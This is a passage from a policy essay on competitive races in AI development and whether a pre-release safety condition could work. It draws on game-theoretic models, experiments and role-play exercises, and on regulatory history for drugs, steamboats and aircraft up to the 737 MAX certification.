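In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when a rule would improve on what developers would do without it. Their race has many rounds. In each round, careful developers give up a small part of their payoff and move at a speed of 1. Careless ones give up nothing and move faster, at 1.5 in the main example, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns the most, even if they would all earn more by following another.

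When the final prize is large and close, the result depends mostly on the risk of a setback. If every developer is careless, the prize arrives 1.5 times as fast, which is worth a risk of up to one third, because 1.5 times a two-thirds chance of avoiding a setback is 1. But a careless developer racing against a careful one takes the whole prize instead of sharing it, so carelessness spreads at any risk below about 78 per cent.

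Below 33 per cent, developers are careless and better off for it, and a safety rule would only slow them down. Above 78 per cent, they are careful without a rule. A rule helps between those figures, where developers are careless even though they would all gain if everyone were careful. Han and colleagues found that this middle range widens as more developers join the race, because at least one of them is more likely to be careless and win.

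When the prize is far off, developers care more about what they earn in each round, and caution spreads more easily. Under some conditions too many developers become cautious, and Han and colleagues conclude that governments should then encourage risk-taking.

That conclusion depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average payoff, and in their model a setback harms only the careless developer or, in an extension, all the developers. Investors might reasonably accept a 30 per cent chance of losing their money on a fast project, but that does not mean the public should accept a 30 per cent chance of an epidemic. The warning about needless rules therefore applies best to ordinary commercial failures. For harms that fall mainly on outsiders, a rule could be worthwhile even if the risk is much lower.

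### Trust and the ability to see what rivals do

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, approached the same problem by asking what would make companies cooperate. All three were then at OpenAI. They started from a general version of the two-lab game, in which the payoffs can take any value, and identified five factors that make a company more likely to develop AI responsibly:

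- it trusts the other company to do the same;
- it gains a lot if both are responsible;
- it loses little if it is responsible and the other is not;
- it gains little by being the only careless one;
- it loses a lot if both are careless.

Trust and incentives reinforce each other. A fine for skipping tests makes Birch more likely to test, which gives Alder more reason to trust Birch. Askell and colleagues also warn that being first may be worth less than companies think, because a latecomer can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They say they are analyzing the more pessimistic scenarios.

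*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Executives in an assurance game would also say they favored a joint pause, although they could say so without committing to anything.

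In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms develop a technology, and the further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm can irreversibly stop development at any time. If the risk is small compared with the profit from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is large, it wants to stop, provided its rival stops too. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, they never go beyond a certain point, though they may go further than a monopolist would.

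If two competing firms have slow or unreliable information about each other, they may never stop. A firm that stops alone falls behind before its rival notices, so both may continue until disaster is certain. The result also depends on whether each firm believes that the other is rational or suspects that it would never stop. With little trust, they always race to disaster, while with moderate trust they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. Better monitoring does not always help in the moderate case. If a firm can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first, and the agreement to stop together can break down. Even faster monitoring can restore the agreement.

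A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can slow down, pause and start again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster can happen only while the most capable model is ahead of that knowledge. When the danger is low, both firms race in equilibrium. When it is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the leader waits for safety knowledge to catch up. In between, both outcomes are possible. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but even very fast research does not rule out racing.

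Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can sometimes restrain themselves without a government. But restraint becomes harder if firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while, because one firm can then build up a lead before its rival responds. A safety condition that applied only to release would not solve this problem.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons for moving too fast: firms care less about the future than the present, part of the harm from a disaster falls on others, and being ahead brings a prize. Merging all the labs into one would remove the contest for the prize, but the remaining lab would still care less about the future than the present. The paper also cites Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, who found that an industry split among more firms shifts resources towards speed.

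Other researchers have looked for agreements that states would keep out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models a choice between racing and a moratorium, with a payoff of 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely. W is the size of the winner's advantage, so when W is small, the loser does almost as well as the winner and states have little reason to take risks. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a pact to make losing more tolerable, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. When the rewards of leadership are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is within a certain range.

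### Experiments with real players

All of these models assume that players calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people play such a race. Paired participants chose between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, but it also raised their risk of a setback after winning or tying. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one in five chance of being the last.

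The researchers set the maximum risk of a setback at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. They had predicted that participants would behave more safely at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but found no difference. A separate measure of each person's attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. Participants often chose "Unsafe" even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent.

The rival's behaviour was a better predictor of unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people and found that the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 80 to 90 per cent higher after the opponent had made one. People who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of a player's position was barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in another. Both findings came from unplanned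 analyses and need replication before anyone relies on them.

The experiment also cannot show how much danger competition causes, because every participant faced the same competition. A comparison with people developing alone, or under a rule that punished unsafe choices, would be more useful for judging a safety condition. Frontier language models would be poor substitutes for people in such comparisons. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gave them the same game and found that their strategies were more extreme than people's.

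### The Intelligence Rising exercises

Participants in role-play exercises have more freedom than players in an experiment, because they can negotiate, lie, spy or invent a policy nobody had planned for. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports observations from 43 games of the exercise Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

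Teams play the US and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. In each turn, which represents about two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to use its research capacity. Teams can keep these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. If a team deploys it, the facilitator checks whether it is safe, usually with another roll.

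Most games had 8 to 12 players. Some groups came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks and universities, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very concerned about AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Teams playing companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it internally, and some turned to safety research only near the end. Governments mostly reacted to problems that earlier technology had already caused. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. The few agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly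 often failed because someone secretly broke them.

Games went better when states coordinated and when players paused before anyone reached the most advanced level. Some players accepted restraint while that level was still some way off, but no player who reached it gave it up. This is a reason to set a safety requirement well before a company has a finished model that it wants to release.

However, researchers cannot estimate probabilities from the games. Gruetzemacher, Avin and fellow facilitator James Fox helped design the game, ran it and wrote up their own impressions. They had completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. The rules also encourage a race. Companies pull ahead unless governments act early, technology advances faster than the designers expected in reality, teams have victory conditions to meet, and reckless companies face no customers or courts after the last turn.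 Most players were young, educated and from Europe or North America, so their portrayal of Chinese leaders is weak evidence about China.

In 2023 the designers added a set of policies for governing frontier AI, based on recent research, but the paper excludes the games that used it. This omission matters especially for a safety condition, because the 43 games provide little evidence of how players would behave if strong regulation were an established option.

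Role-play is more useful for finding moves that a mathematical model leaves out. For example, players stole model weights or research secrets in nearly all the games, but labs in the worked game cannot steal anything. Theft would weaken a safety condition if a foreign rival could copy a model while its developer was still testing it. A rule that delays release may therefore need to require good security as well.

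### What the models leave out

Race models are simple by design. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that it assumes two identical players, although real races may include many companies and smaller states. It also treats the growth of safety knowledge as fixed, but developers can choose how much to spend on safety research. Several models also leave out pressures that make companies careful in other industries.

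One such pressure is that customers may pay for safety. In the worked game, whoever releases first takes the whole prize. If customers worth more than half the market waited for a tested model, Alder would do at least as well by testing as by rushing, even if Birch rushed, apart from the small added risk of a second release. A bank or hospital might well wait. But Askell and colleagues share Tutt's doubt that buyers can judge such complex products. Independent tests could strengthen this pressure by giving buyers results to compare.

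Liability also changes the payoffs. Suppose the winner must pay damages, on top of D, if its model causes a disaster. When both labs rush, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and the winner has a 20 per cent chance of having to pay, so each lab's expected payment is only a tenth of the damages. The damages would have to exceed 50, five times the prize, to make testing the best choice whatever the rival does. The fine for skipping the test needed to exceed only 5, because a lab would pay it every time it skipped. Liability could therefore be enough for moderate harms, but not for a catastrophe whose damages the company could not pay.

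Finally, companies usually compete more than once. If D is 10, Alder expects 4.8 from each race in which both labs test. It would get 8 by rushing once, but if Birch then rushed in every later race, Alder would expect only 3 from each. Testing is the better strategy as long as the probability of another race is at least 64 per cent and Birch can find out whether Alder tested. For this reason, Askell and colleagues think one-off games make the problem look harder to solve than it is. They add that very rapid progress would make the real race more like a one-off game. If the winner gained a permanent lead, Birch would have no later race to retaliate in.

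## Medicines: how approval before sale became law

Drug makers in the United States have competed under a binding safety condition for more than sixty years. Their history provides evidence about whether real competitors would submit to such a condition, which game models cannot provide. Drug makers race for patents and customers, and delay costs them money, as it would Alder, but none may normally sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Congress built up this rule in laws passed in 1906, 1938 and 1962, gradually moving the burden of proof from the government to the manufacturer.

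### 1906: policing the label

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned the sale of adulterated or misbranded medicines across state lines. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) reports that firms did not have to send the government any information before selling a drug, and that officials had to prove a label was false and misleading before they could take the product off the market. After officials seized a worthless cancer treatment in 1910, the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not cover false claims about whether a medicine worked. Congress responded in 1912 by banning such claims if the seller intended to defraud, so officials had to prove what the seller knew. A former shirt salesman promoted Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed, as a treatment for diabetes. The government took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken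 it, but the jury found in his favour.

Even the government's successful cases were slow. In one, it took ten years and $75,000 to get fraudulent tuberculosis claims off the label of a product that had started out as a horse liniment, as Cavers recounts in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. The law also gave officials no power to stop the sale of a medicine, however lethal, if its label was acceptable and it matched the strength its maker claimed.

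### 1938: sale unless the regulator objects

In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, began the effort to replace the 1906 Act. Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the first bill, describes the next five years as a campaign of attrition. Almost every member of Congress had an affected business in his district. Makers of patent medicines opposed the government's power to seize a product in many places at once, and apple growers opposed its limits on pesticide residues. Newspapers feared for their advertising revenue and mostly ignored the bill. The drafters did not propose a licensing system. Cavers thought Congress would never have passed one, and he doubted that anyone could yet solve the scientific problems of running it.

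By 1937 Congress had settled most of the arguments but was no longer making progress. That autumn, a new medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats. Ballentine (1981) describes the case in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*. Doctors had safely prescribed sulfanilamide for infections in tablets and powder, and the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell it as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". A few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, but no law required them.

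The FDA could seize the product only because its label was false. An elixir contains alcohol, and this one did not. If Massengill had called it a solution, the agency would have had no legal power to recover it. Almost all of the agency's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, and they and local officials retrieved more than 234 of the 240 gallons.

The *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) required the maker of a new drug to file an application before selling it across state lines. The application had to include full reports of the safety tests, a list of ingredients and a description of the manufacturing methods. It took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the government refused it or postponed the date, which could be no later than 180 days after filing. Officials had to refuse the application if the tests showed that the drug was unsafe, if the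 tests did not show that it was safe, or if there was too little information to tell. The manufacturer therefore had to show that the drug was safe, but an application could still take effect without that proof if officials did not act in time.

The bills that Congress had been debating since 1933 contained no such requirement. Cavers admits that the Elixir disaster could well have happened even if one of these bills had been law, although officials could then have seized the medicine as dangerous. Members of Congress wrote the clause on new drugs after the deaths and added it to the pending bill.

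### 1962: no sale without a decision

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the German firm Chemie Grünenthal sold thalidomide as a sleeping pill, and thousands of babies in Western Europe were born with severe malformations after their mothers took it. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept it off the American market. Under the 1938 Act, the application to sell it would have taken effect if the FDA had not responded. Some American doctors still received the drug for experimental use, and the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* counts 17 cases of birth defects linked to it in the United States.

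Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on the high price of drugs that hardly worked, and he already had a bill. It lacked support in the Senate until the thalidomide tragedy, according to *Orphans in the Market*, and then passed after heavy revisions that removed most of its measures on prices. The law's main new requirement, proof that drugs worked, came from Kefauver's hearings and did not quite fit the disaster, because the existing safety rule had already stopped thalidomide from going on sale.

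Under the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, a firm could sell a new drug only after the government had approved it. The government had 180 days to approve the application or offer the firm a hearing, but the drug stayed off the market even if officials missed the deadline. The firm also had to supply "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the law defined as adequate and well-controlled studies, including studies in patients. Other provisions dealt more directly with what had happened to the 17 American families. They let the government require animal tests before a firm gave a drug to people, and required researchers to obtain patients' consent, with some exceptions.

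The new standard also applied to products already on sale. In a 1973 U.S. Supreme Court case, a company selling medicines that contained citrus bioflavonoid had submitted no controlled studies, and the FDA commissioner had withdrawn its approvals.

In both 1938 and 1962, a disaster led Congress to pass a bill that reformers had already drafted, and the draft shaped the final law as much as the disaster did. People who want a safety condition for AI therefore have a reason to work out the details before an accident. But these two cases do not prove that a draft and an accident are enough to get a law passed. In 1937 the FDA's head, Walter Campbell, complained that the drug dinitrophenol was still killing and blinding people years after it went on sale. Those injuries had continued while the reform bill was before Congress, and the bill had still not passed.

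### Why drug makers complied

Exclusion from the market threatened drug companies far more than prosecution did. A first offence under the 1938 Act carried a fine of at most $1,000, a year in prison, or both, so fear of prosecution explains little of the industry's obedience. Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2007), his history of the FDA, that a veto before sale gives the agency much more influence than other agencies get from fines and seizures afterwards, even though it has fewer resources than most of them. That influence extends beyond testing to companies' factories and advertising.

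The veto also affects foreign companies. The United States has the world's largest drug market and, when Carpenter was writing, was the only major economy without explicit price controls or national health insurance. No large drug maker could afford to give up this market, so a national rule came close to passing the coverage test worldwide without a treaty. Companies could still launch elsewhere first. By the 1970s American firms were increasingly introducing new drugs abroad before seeking approval at home, and they set up production overseas because they could not export unapproved drugs.

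Companies could also gain from approval before sale. When buyers cannot tell a good medicine from a useless one, they will not pay much for either, which hurts honest firms as well as quacks. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, model a market in which every product must pass a fair test before sale. The test keeps out some bad products and gives buyers more information about the rest, so it can increase the amount people buy. Some companies saw this advantage before 1938. Cavers reports that more and more of the leading food and drug advertisers came to believe that only the FDA could control the "black sheep" of their industries. Others chose not to kill the reform bill because they feared losing the public's goodwill.

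The FDA's reputation strengthened the system over time. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette, in *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), that Kelsey's refusal of thalidomide was the most vivid event in building that reputation. Politicians and drug companies have since used the agency's image as a protector to promote their own aims. Companies also fear the agency. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason's review of Carpenter's book, quotes the biotechnology executive Kirk Raab as saying that firms should regard the FDA as "the boss."

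Established drug companies might support approval because small rivals cannot afford it. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that regulation had been a major cause of higher costs and risks in developing drugs, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies. The companies' public statements would probably sound the same if they supported approval because patients trust approved drugs.

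### What approval cost

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure the downsides of the 1962 law. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs containing a single chemical formula that nobody has sold before. American firms introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

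Peltzman estimated what would have happened without the law by fitting a statistical model to data from 1948 to 1962. The model predicted the number of new drugs from prescriptions sold, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962 it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so he attributed the entire fall to the law. He then compared the value of the missing drugs with the money patients no longer wasted on ineffective ones. He concluded that the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all spending on drugs. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reports his estimate that the withheld drugs could have prevented $300–400 million worth of sickness and death a year.

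Introductions of new drugs clearly fell, but the cause is less certain. They had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model attributes that drop to market conditions, but it rests on 15 yearly observations, too few to rule out a longer decline with other causes. Thalidomide would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law. The article also leaves out the law's effects on safety, which Peltzman discussed in a longer study, so its estimate of the net loss does not include the benefit of any disaster the law prevented.

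Comparisons with Europe, where critics said new drugs arrived sooner, avoid some of these problems. Peltzman cites figures showing that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. British firms also knew about thalidomide and worked from the same science, so neither general caution nor a shortage of ideas can easily account for the change. This is good evidence of what critics called a "drug lag". But Britain also tightened its rules in the 1960s, and a count of drugs does not show whether the drugs Americans went without were effective. Peltzman also points out that the comparison understates the effect of American rules if they discouraged firms from developing a drug for either market.

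The 1962 law therefore probably reduced the supply of new drugs substantially, but whether there was a net loss, and how large it was, depends on how much the law improved safety. A 1977 essay in the archive of the Cato Institute describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" that policy experts gave such calculations. It also says that the balance between a drug's risks and benefits depends partly on values that people may not share.

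### Fees and deadlines

Because applications no longer took effect automatically if the FDA didn't respond, it could take longer to decide. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) covers all 1,355 new drugs the FDA approved from 1980 to 2022. For those approved before late 1992, the median time from application to approval was 26.6 months, more than four times the 180 days in the 1962 law. This includes any time companies took to answer questions.

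In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies for reviews. In return, the agency agreed to targets, such as completing reviews within ten months by 2002. Meadows reports that the fees paid for a 60 per cent increase in review staff. For drugs approved after a further reform in 2012, the median time fell to 9.9 months, and average annual approvals rose to 45, from 23 before the fees. Other laws and advances in biotechnology contributed to the increase in approvals. Still, much of the earlier delay evidently came from a shortage of reviewers and had little to do with the safety standard. A new AI regulator could create the same kind of delay if Congress gave it a veto without enough staff.

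If the agency misses a review target under this system, the drug does not automatically go on the market, as it could under the 1938 law when the agency failed to respond. But the agency now depends on payments from the companies whose drugs it reviews, and faster review is not evidence of better decisions. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues conclude that Congress achieved its goal of getting more drugs to market sooner, while the value of many of those drugs to patients remains unclear.

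### How the rule bends in an emergency

During the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, patients and activists campaigned for quicker access to experimental drugs. For people who expected to die within a few years, waiting for proof could be more dangerous than taking an unproven drug. A 1987 regulation let patients with a life-threatening disease and no alternative take promising drugs while trials continued. In 1992 the FDA formalised accelerated approval, which lets a firm sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as a shrinking tumour that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit.

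Accelerated approval lets a firm sell a drug before proving that patients live longer or feel better. The firm must still run trials, satisfy the FDA that the drug is safe and obtain approval before sale, and it must confirm the benefit afterwards. The exception has spread well beyond AIDS. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues count 133 drugs approved this way by 2022, of which 20 were antivirals and 89 were cancer or immune-system drugs. In 2012 Congress also dropped the requirement that such a drug offer a meaningful benefit over existing treatments.

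Congress created a broader emergency power in 2004 to speed up the distribution of treatments after a chemical, biological or nuclear attack. The FDA used it for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, while companies and governments in several countries were racing to be first. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August, before completing a large trial. The FDA still insisted on randomised trials with a placebo group, and wanted half of the participants followed for at least two months after their last dose. It authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, in December, after a trial with more than 40,000 participants.

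The emergency power replaced "substantial evidence" of effectiveness with a reasonable belief that the vaccine might work and that its benefits outweighed its risks. It also let vaccination begin before the FDA had the longer follow-up and complete manufacturing review needed for a full licence, which the Pfizer vaccine received in August 2021. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that accelerated approval brought unprecedented net benefits. This is strong evidence for hurrying an effective vaccine in a pandemic, but not for skipping the trial, because a useless vaccine would not have brought those benefits however early it arrived.

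The FDA lowered its standard because people were dying of a disease the product could prevent. It did not lower the standard further to catch up with Russia. A safety condition for AI could include a similar exception for emergencies and still pass the no-waiver test. The law would have to state what counts as an emergency and which tests remain compulsory, because otherwise a government could treat losing a race as an emergency and use the exception as a waiver.

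### How far AI models resemble drugs

AI shares several features that made approval work for drugs, including buyers who cannot judge the product and companies that want access to the American market. But a drug maker that stays out of that market loses its best source of profit, while a developer that publishes its model weights for free has no sales to lose. Inspectors also could not recover those weights as they recovered the Elixir.

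A drug also has defined uses. Under the 1962 law, reviewers judge whether it will have the effect its maker claims "under the conditions of use" on the label, so they know which patients and doses to study. They can accept severe side effects in a cancer drug that they would never accept in a headache pill. A frontier model has no defined uses, so most proposals for an AI regulator concentrate on a few catastrophic dangers and would not require developers to prove that the model does its job well. That standard of proof is closer to the 1938 drug law than to the 1962 one.

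Drugs also stay the same after approval, because the manufacturer must disclose the composition and control production so that each batch matches the one in the trial. A developer can copy model weights more exactly than a factory can copy a tablet, but it keeps changing the filters, instructions and tools around the model. A regulator would have to decide which of these changes need a new review. It would also have to work faster than the FDA. If rivals can match a leading model within months, customers could lose interest in it before a 9.9-month review ends.

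Drugs and AI models differ most in what testers can measure. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to one group and not to another, then count recoveries and deaths. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, researchers who give the drug to 3,000 people have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The participants consent, and they bear most of the risk. No one can ethically run a trial to find out whether an AI model helps someone start an epidemic, and the victims would not be the people who chose to use the model. AI testers have to rely on an indirect result, as in Alder's test with volunteers. Such a result is a surrogate endpoint, like a shrinking tumour in a drug trial. A drug company can follow patients after approval to learn whether the surrogate predicted the real outcome, but an AI developer could confirm a prediction of catastrophe only if the catastrophe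 happened.

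## Steamboats, aircraft, nuclear power and genetic engineering

Drug approval is a favourable case for supporters of a safety condition because the FDA could keep companies out of the world's largest market. Four other technologies also developed while companies, laboratories or states were competing with one another. These cases differ in what prompted a rule, who resisted it, who enforced it, how long it took, and whether competition later weakened it.

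### Steamboats

Exploding boilers on steamboats led to the first federal safety law in the United States. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains why most explosions happened at or near a dock. A boat that stopped for passengers usually kept its fires burning so that it could leave quickly. But until about 1850, the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal.

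Captains also competed on speed. In April 1838 the *Moselle* was the fastest boat on the western rivers, but a rival had recently come close to matching it, and according to White (2019), in *Blood and Steam*, the captain wanted to protect the boat's reputation. Observers at Cincinnati thought the steam pressure was unusually high, and one man got off in protest. All four boilers then exploded. White puts the dead at 81 and Langlois and colleagues at 151, while Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* gives figures that imply more than 180. A document printed for the U.S. Congress partly blamed the western rivers' bad record on a "racing and reckless propensity" that western passengers did less to discourage than eastern ones. Langlois and colleagues are less sure that racing caused many explosions.

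Congress had been considering the problem for 14 years by then. In 1824 an explosion in New York harbour killed 13 people, and a bill was introduced but did not pass. In 1830 another explosion killed about 60 at Memphis, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out why boilers burst. The Treasury's own investigators got little help from steamboat owners and officers, who said explosions were none of the government's business. The Institute blew up test boilers in a quarry, disproved several popular theories and recommended inspections. Invention & Technology reports that Congress was still not interested, and that one member wanted the government to "attend to its own business". Opponents of regulation, who tended to be Democrats, appealed to the constitutional protection of property. The Senate passed a bill in January 1838 at the urging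 of a Democratic president, but the House acted only after the *Moselle* exploded.

The Act of 1838 required inspections every six months but gave inspectors no criteria for judging a boiler. An inspector's only income from the job was the $5 the owner paid for each inspection. The law also provided almost no way to stop a boat that failed. It tried to strengthen liability by treating an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages, which Shavell later analysed as the judgment-proof problem.

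In 1852 the U.S. Congress made safety a condition of operating a passenger steamer. Customs officers could not license one until they had "satisfactory evidence" that it complied with the new Act. Inspectors had to test each boiler before its first use and every year afterwards, by filling it with water at one and a half times its permitted working pressure. They could also put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach, so that the crew could not hold it shut to gain speed.

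Steamboat owners on the east coast tended to oppose the new law, while those in the west wanted the government to take over inspection and its costs. Owners also pushed for licences for engineers, who often had as little as three months' training. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have solved a prisoner's dilemma. An owner who hired a cheap, unqualified engineer gained an advantage over competitors who hired qualified ones, but all owners would be better off if none could do this.

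The figures that Langlois and colleagues give for boiler explosions on the western rivers make it possible to calculate the number of deaths before and after each Act:

| Years | Deaths | Deaths per billion miles travelled by passengers and crew |
|---|---|---|
| 1832–38 | 723 | 257 |
| 1839–45 | 450 | 77 |
| 1846–52 | 1,107 | 101 |
| 1853–59 | 467 | 26 |

The 1852 Act seems to have made steamboats safer, but the 1838 Act probably did not. The historian John Burke, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), described a failed unregulated system that gave way to better and better federal rules. Langlois and colleagues argue that boats had been getting safer per mile since the 1820s because mechanics improved the machinery and scientists learned more about steam. When they allowed for this trend, they found no effect from the 1838 Act and a clear one from the 1852 Act. They estimated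 that the explosion rate was 77 per cent lower in 1853, and 42 per cent lower in 1860, than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued without the second law. The law seems to have brought forward an improvement that technology would partly have delivered later. However, the estimate relies on only eight years of data after the Act, and some of the drop may be due to a pump that kept working at the dock, which had come into wide use just before the Act.

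The law exempted ferries, tugs, towing boats and all steamers under 150 tons, according to Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors*. Enforcement depended on who the inspectors were. A letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* praised the early results but complained that a new administration had replaced some of the best supervising inspectors with people who knew nothing about steamboats. The Treasury also backed a warning device that apparently did not work well, and had it installed on hundreds of boats by 1855, according to Bernhardt's (2008) *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*. Owners and inspectors opposed the device, and the boats' engineers resented it as a threat to their control of the machinery. By the early 1860s they had forced the Treasury to abandon it.

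Commercial pressure still led owners to take risks under the 1852 Act. In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* stopped at Vicksburg with a leaking boiler. The government was paying steamboats for each freed Union prisoner they carried home, and the captain would have lost these passengers if he had made a full repair. He accepted a quick patch and took on about 2,000 people, though the boat's legal capacity was 376. The boilers exploded near Memphis two weeks after the boat had passed its inspection, and more than 1,000 people died.

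### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration's history *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation* recounts that by the mid-1920s many people feared chaos from unregulated aircraft and uncertified pilots, and that commercial interests pushed the government to set safety standards because they believed aviation could not reach its full commercial potential without them. As with drugs, honest sellers stood to gain if the public could trust everyone's product.

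Congress nevertheless took about seven years to pass a law. Most of the disagreement was over who should have authority. Some politicians wanted a single department for military and civil aviation, and others doubted that the federal government could regulate flights within a state. President Calvin Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, which recommended keeping the two separate. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* presents the result as a triumph of Coolidge's underrated political skill. The Act required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, issue airworthiness certificates, investigate accidents and, as the FAA notes, foster air commerce. Congress did not remove the promotion of aviation from the regulator's duties until 1996, after a crash in Florida killed 110 people.

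Today a manufacturer needs a type certificate, which approves a design, before it can sell a new airliner. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree which rules apply. For each rule, the manufacturer proposes a way to show compliance, such as a calculation, a laboratory test or a test flight. It then carries out the calculations and tests and submits the results, and FAA pilots also fly the aircraft. A separate certificate covers the factory, and each finished plane needs its own certificate of airworthiness. If a defect appears later, the FAA can order every operator to fix it or stop flying the aircraft.

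The standard depends on how bad a failure would be. A failure that could destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually take to mean no more than one in a billion flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of 5,000 planes that each fly 3,000 hours a year would have such a failure about once in 67 years. Less serious failures are allowed to happen more often, so the limit for each one depends on how the manufacturer classifies it.

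The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything, so it has long authorised some of the manufacturers' own employees to approve work on its behalf. Since 2009 it has delegated this authority to Boeing as an organisation, and Boeing chooses and manages the employees who act for the FAA. These employees know the design best, but they depend on the company whose schedule they may have to delay.

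Competition strained this arrangement. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with more efficient engines. In 2011 American Airlines, until then an exclusive Boeing customer, decided to buy hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing then quickly dropped the idea of an all-new design and put bigger engines on its 737, which had first flown in 1967. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, has a section on competitive pressure.

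Boeing needed only an amended type certificate for the 737 MAX because it was a new version of an old aircraft. *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) counts it as the 12th derivative of the original. The amended certificate made approval faster and let Boeing keep some older features, including a warning system that would not have met the rules for a new design. Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training.

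The new engines changed how the plane handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor. Boeing assumed that if the sensor failed, pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, so it did not classify the failure as catastrophic. In a simulator test in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing later made the software more powerful and persuaded the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

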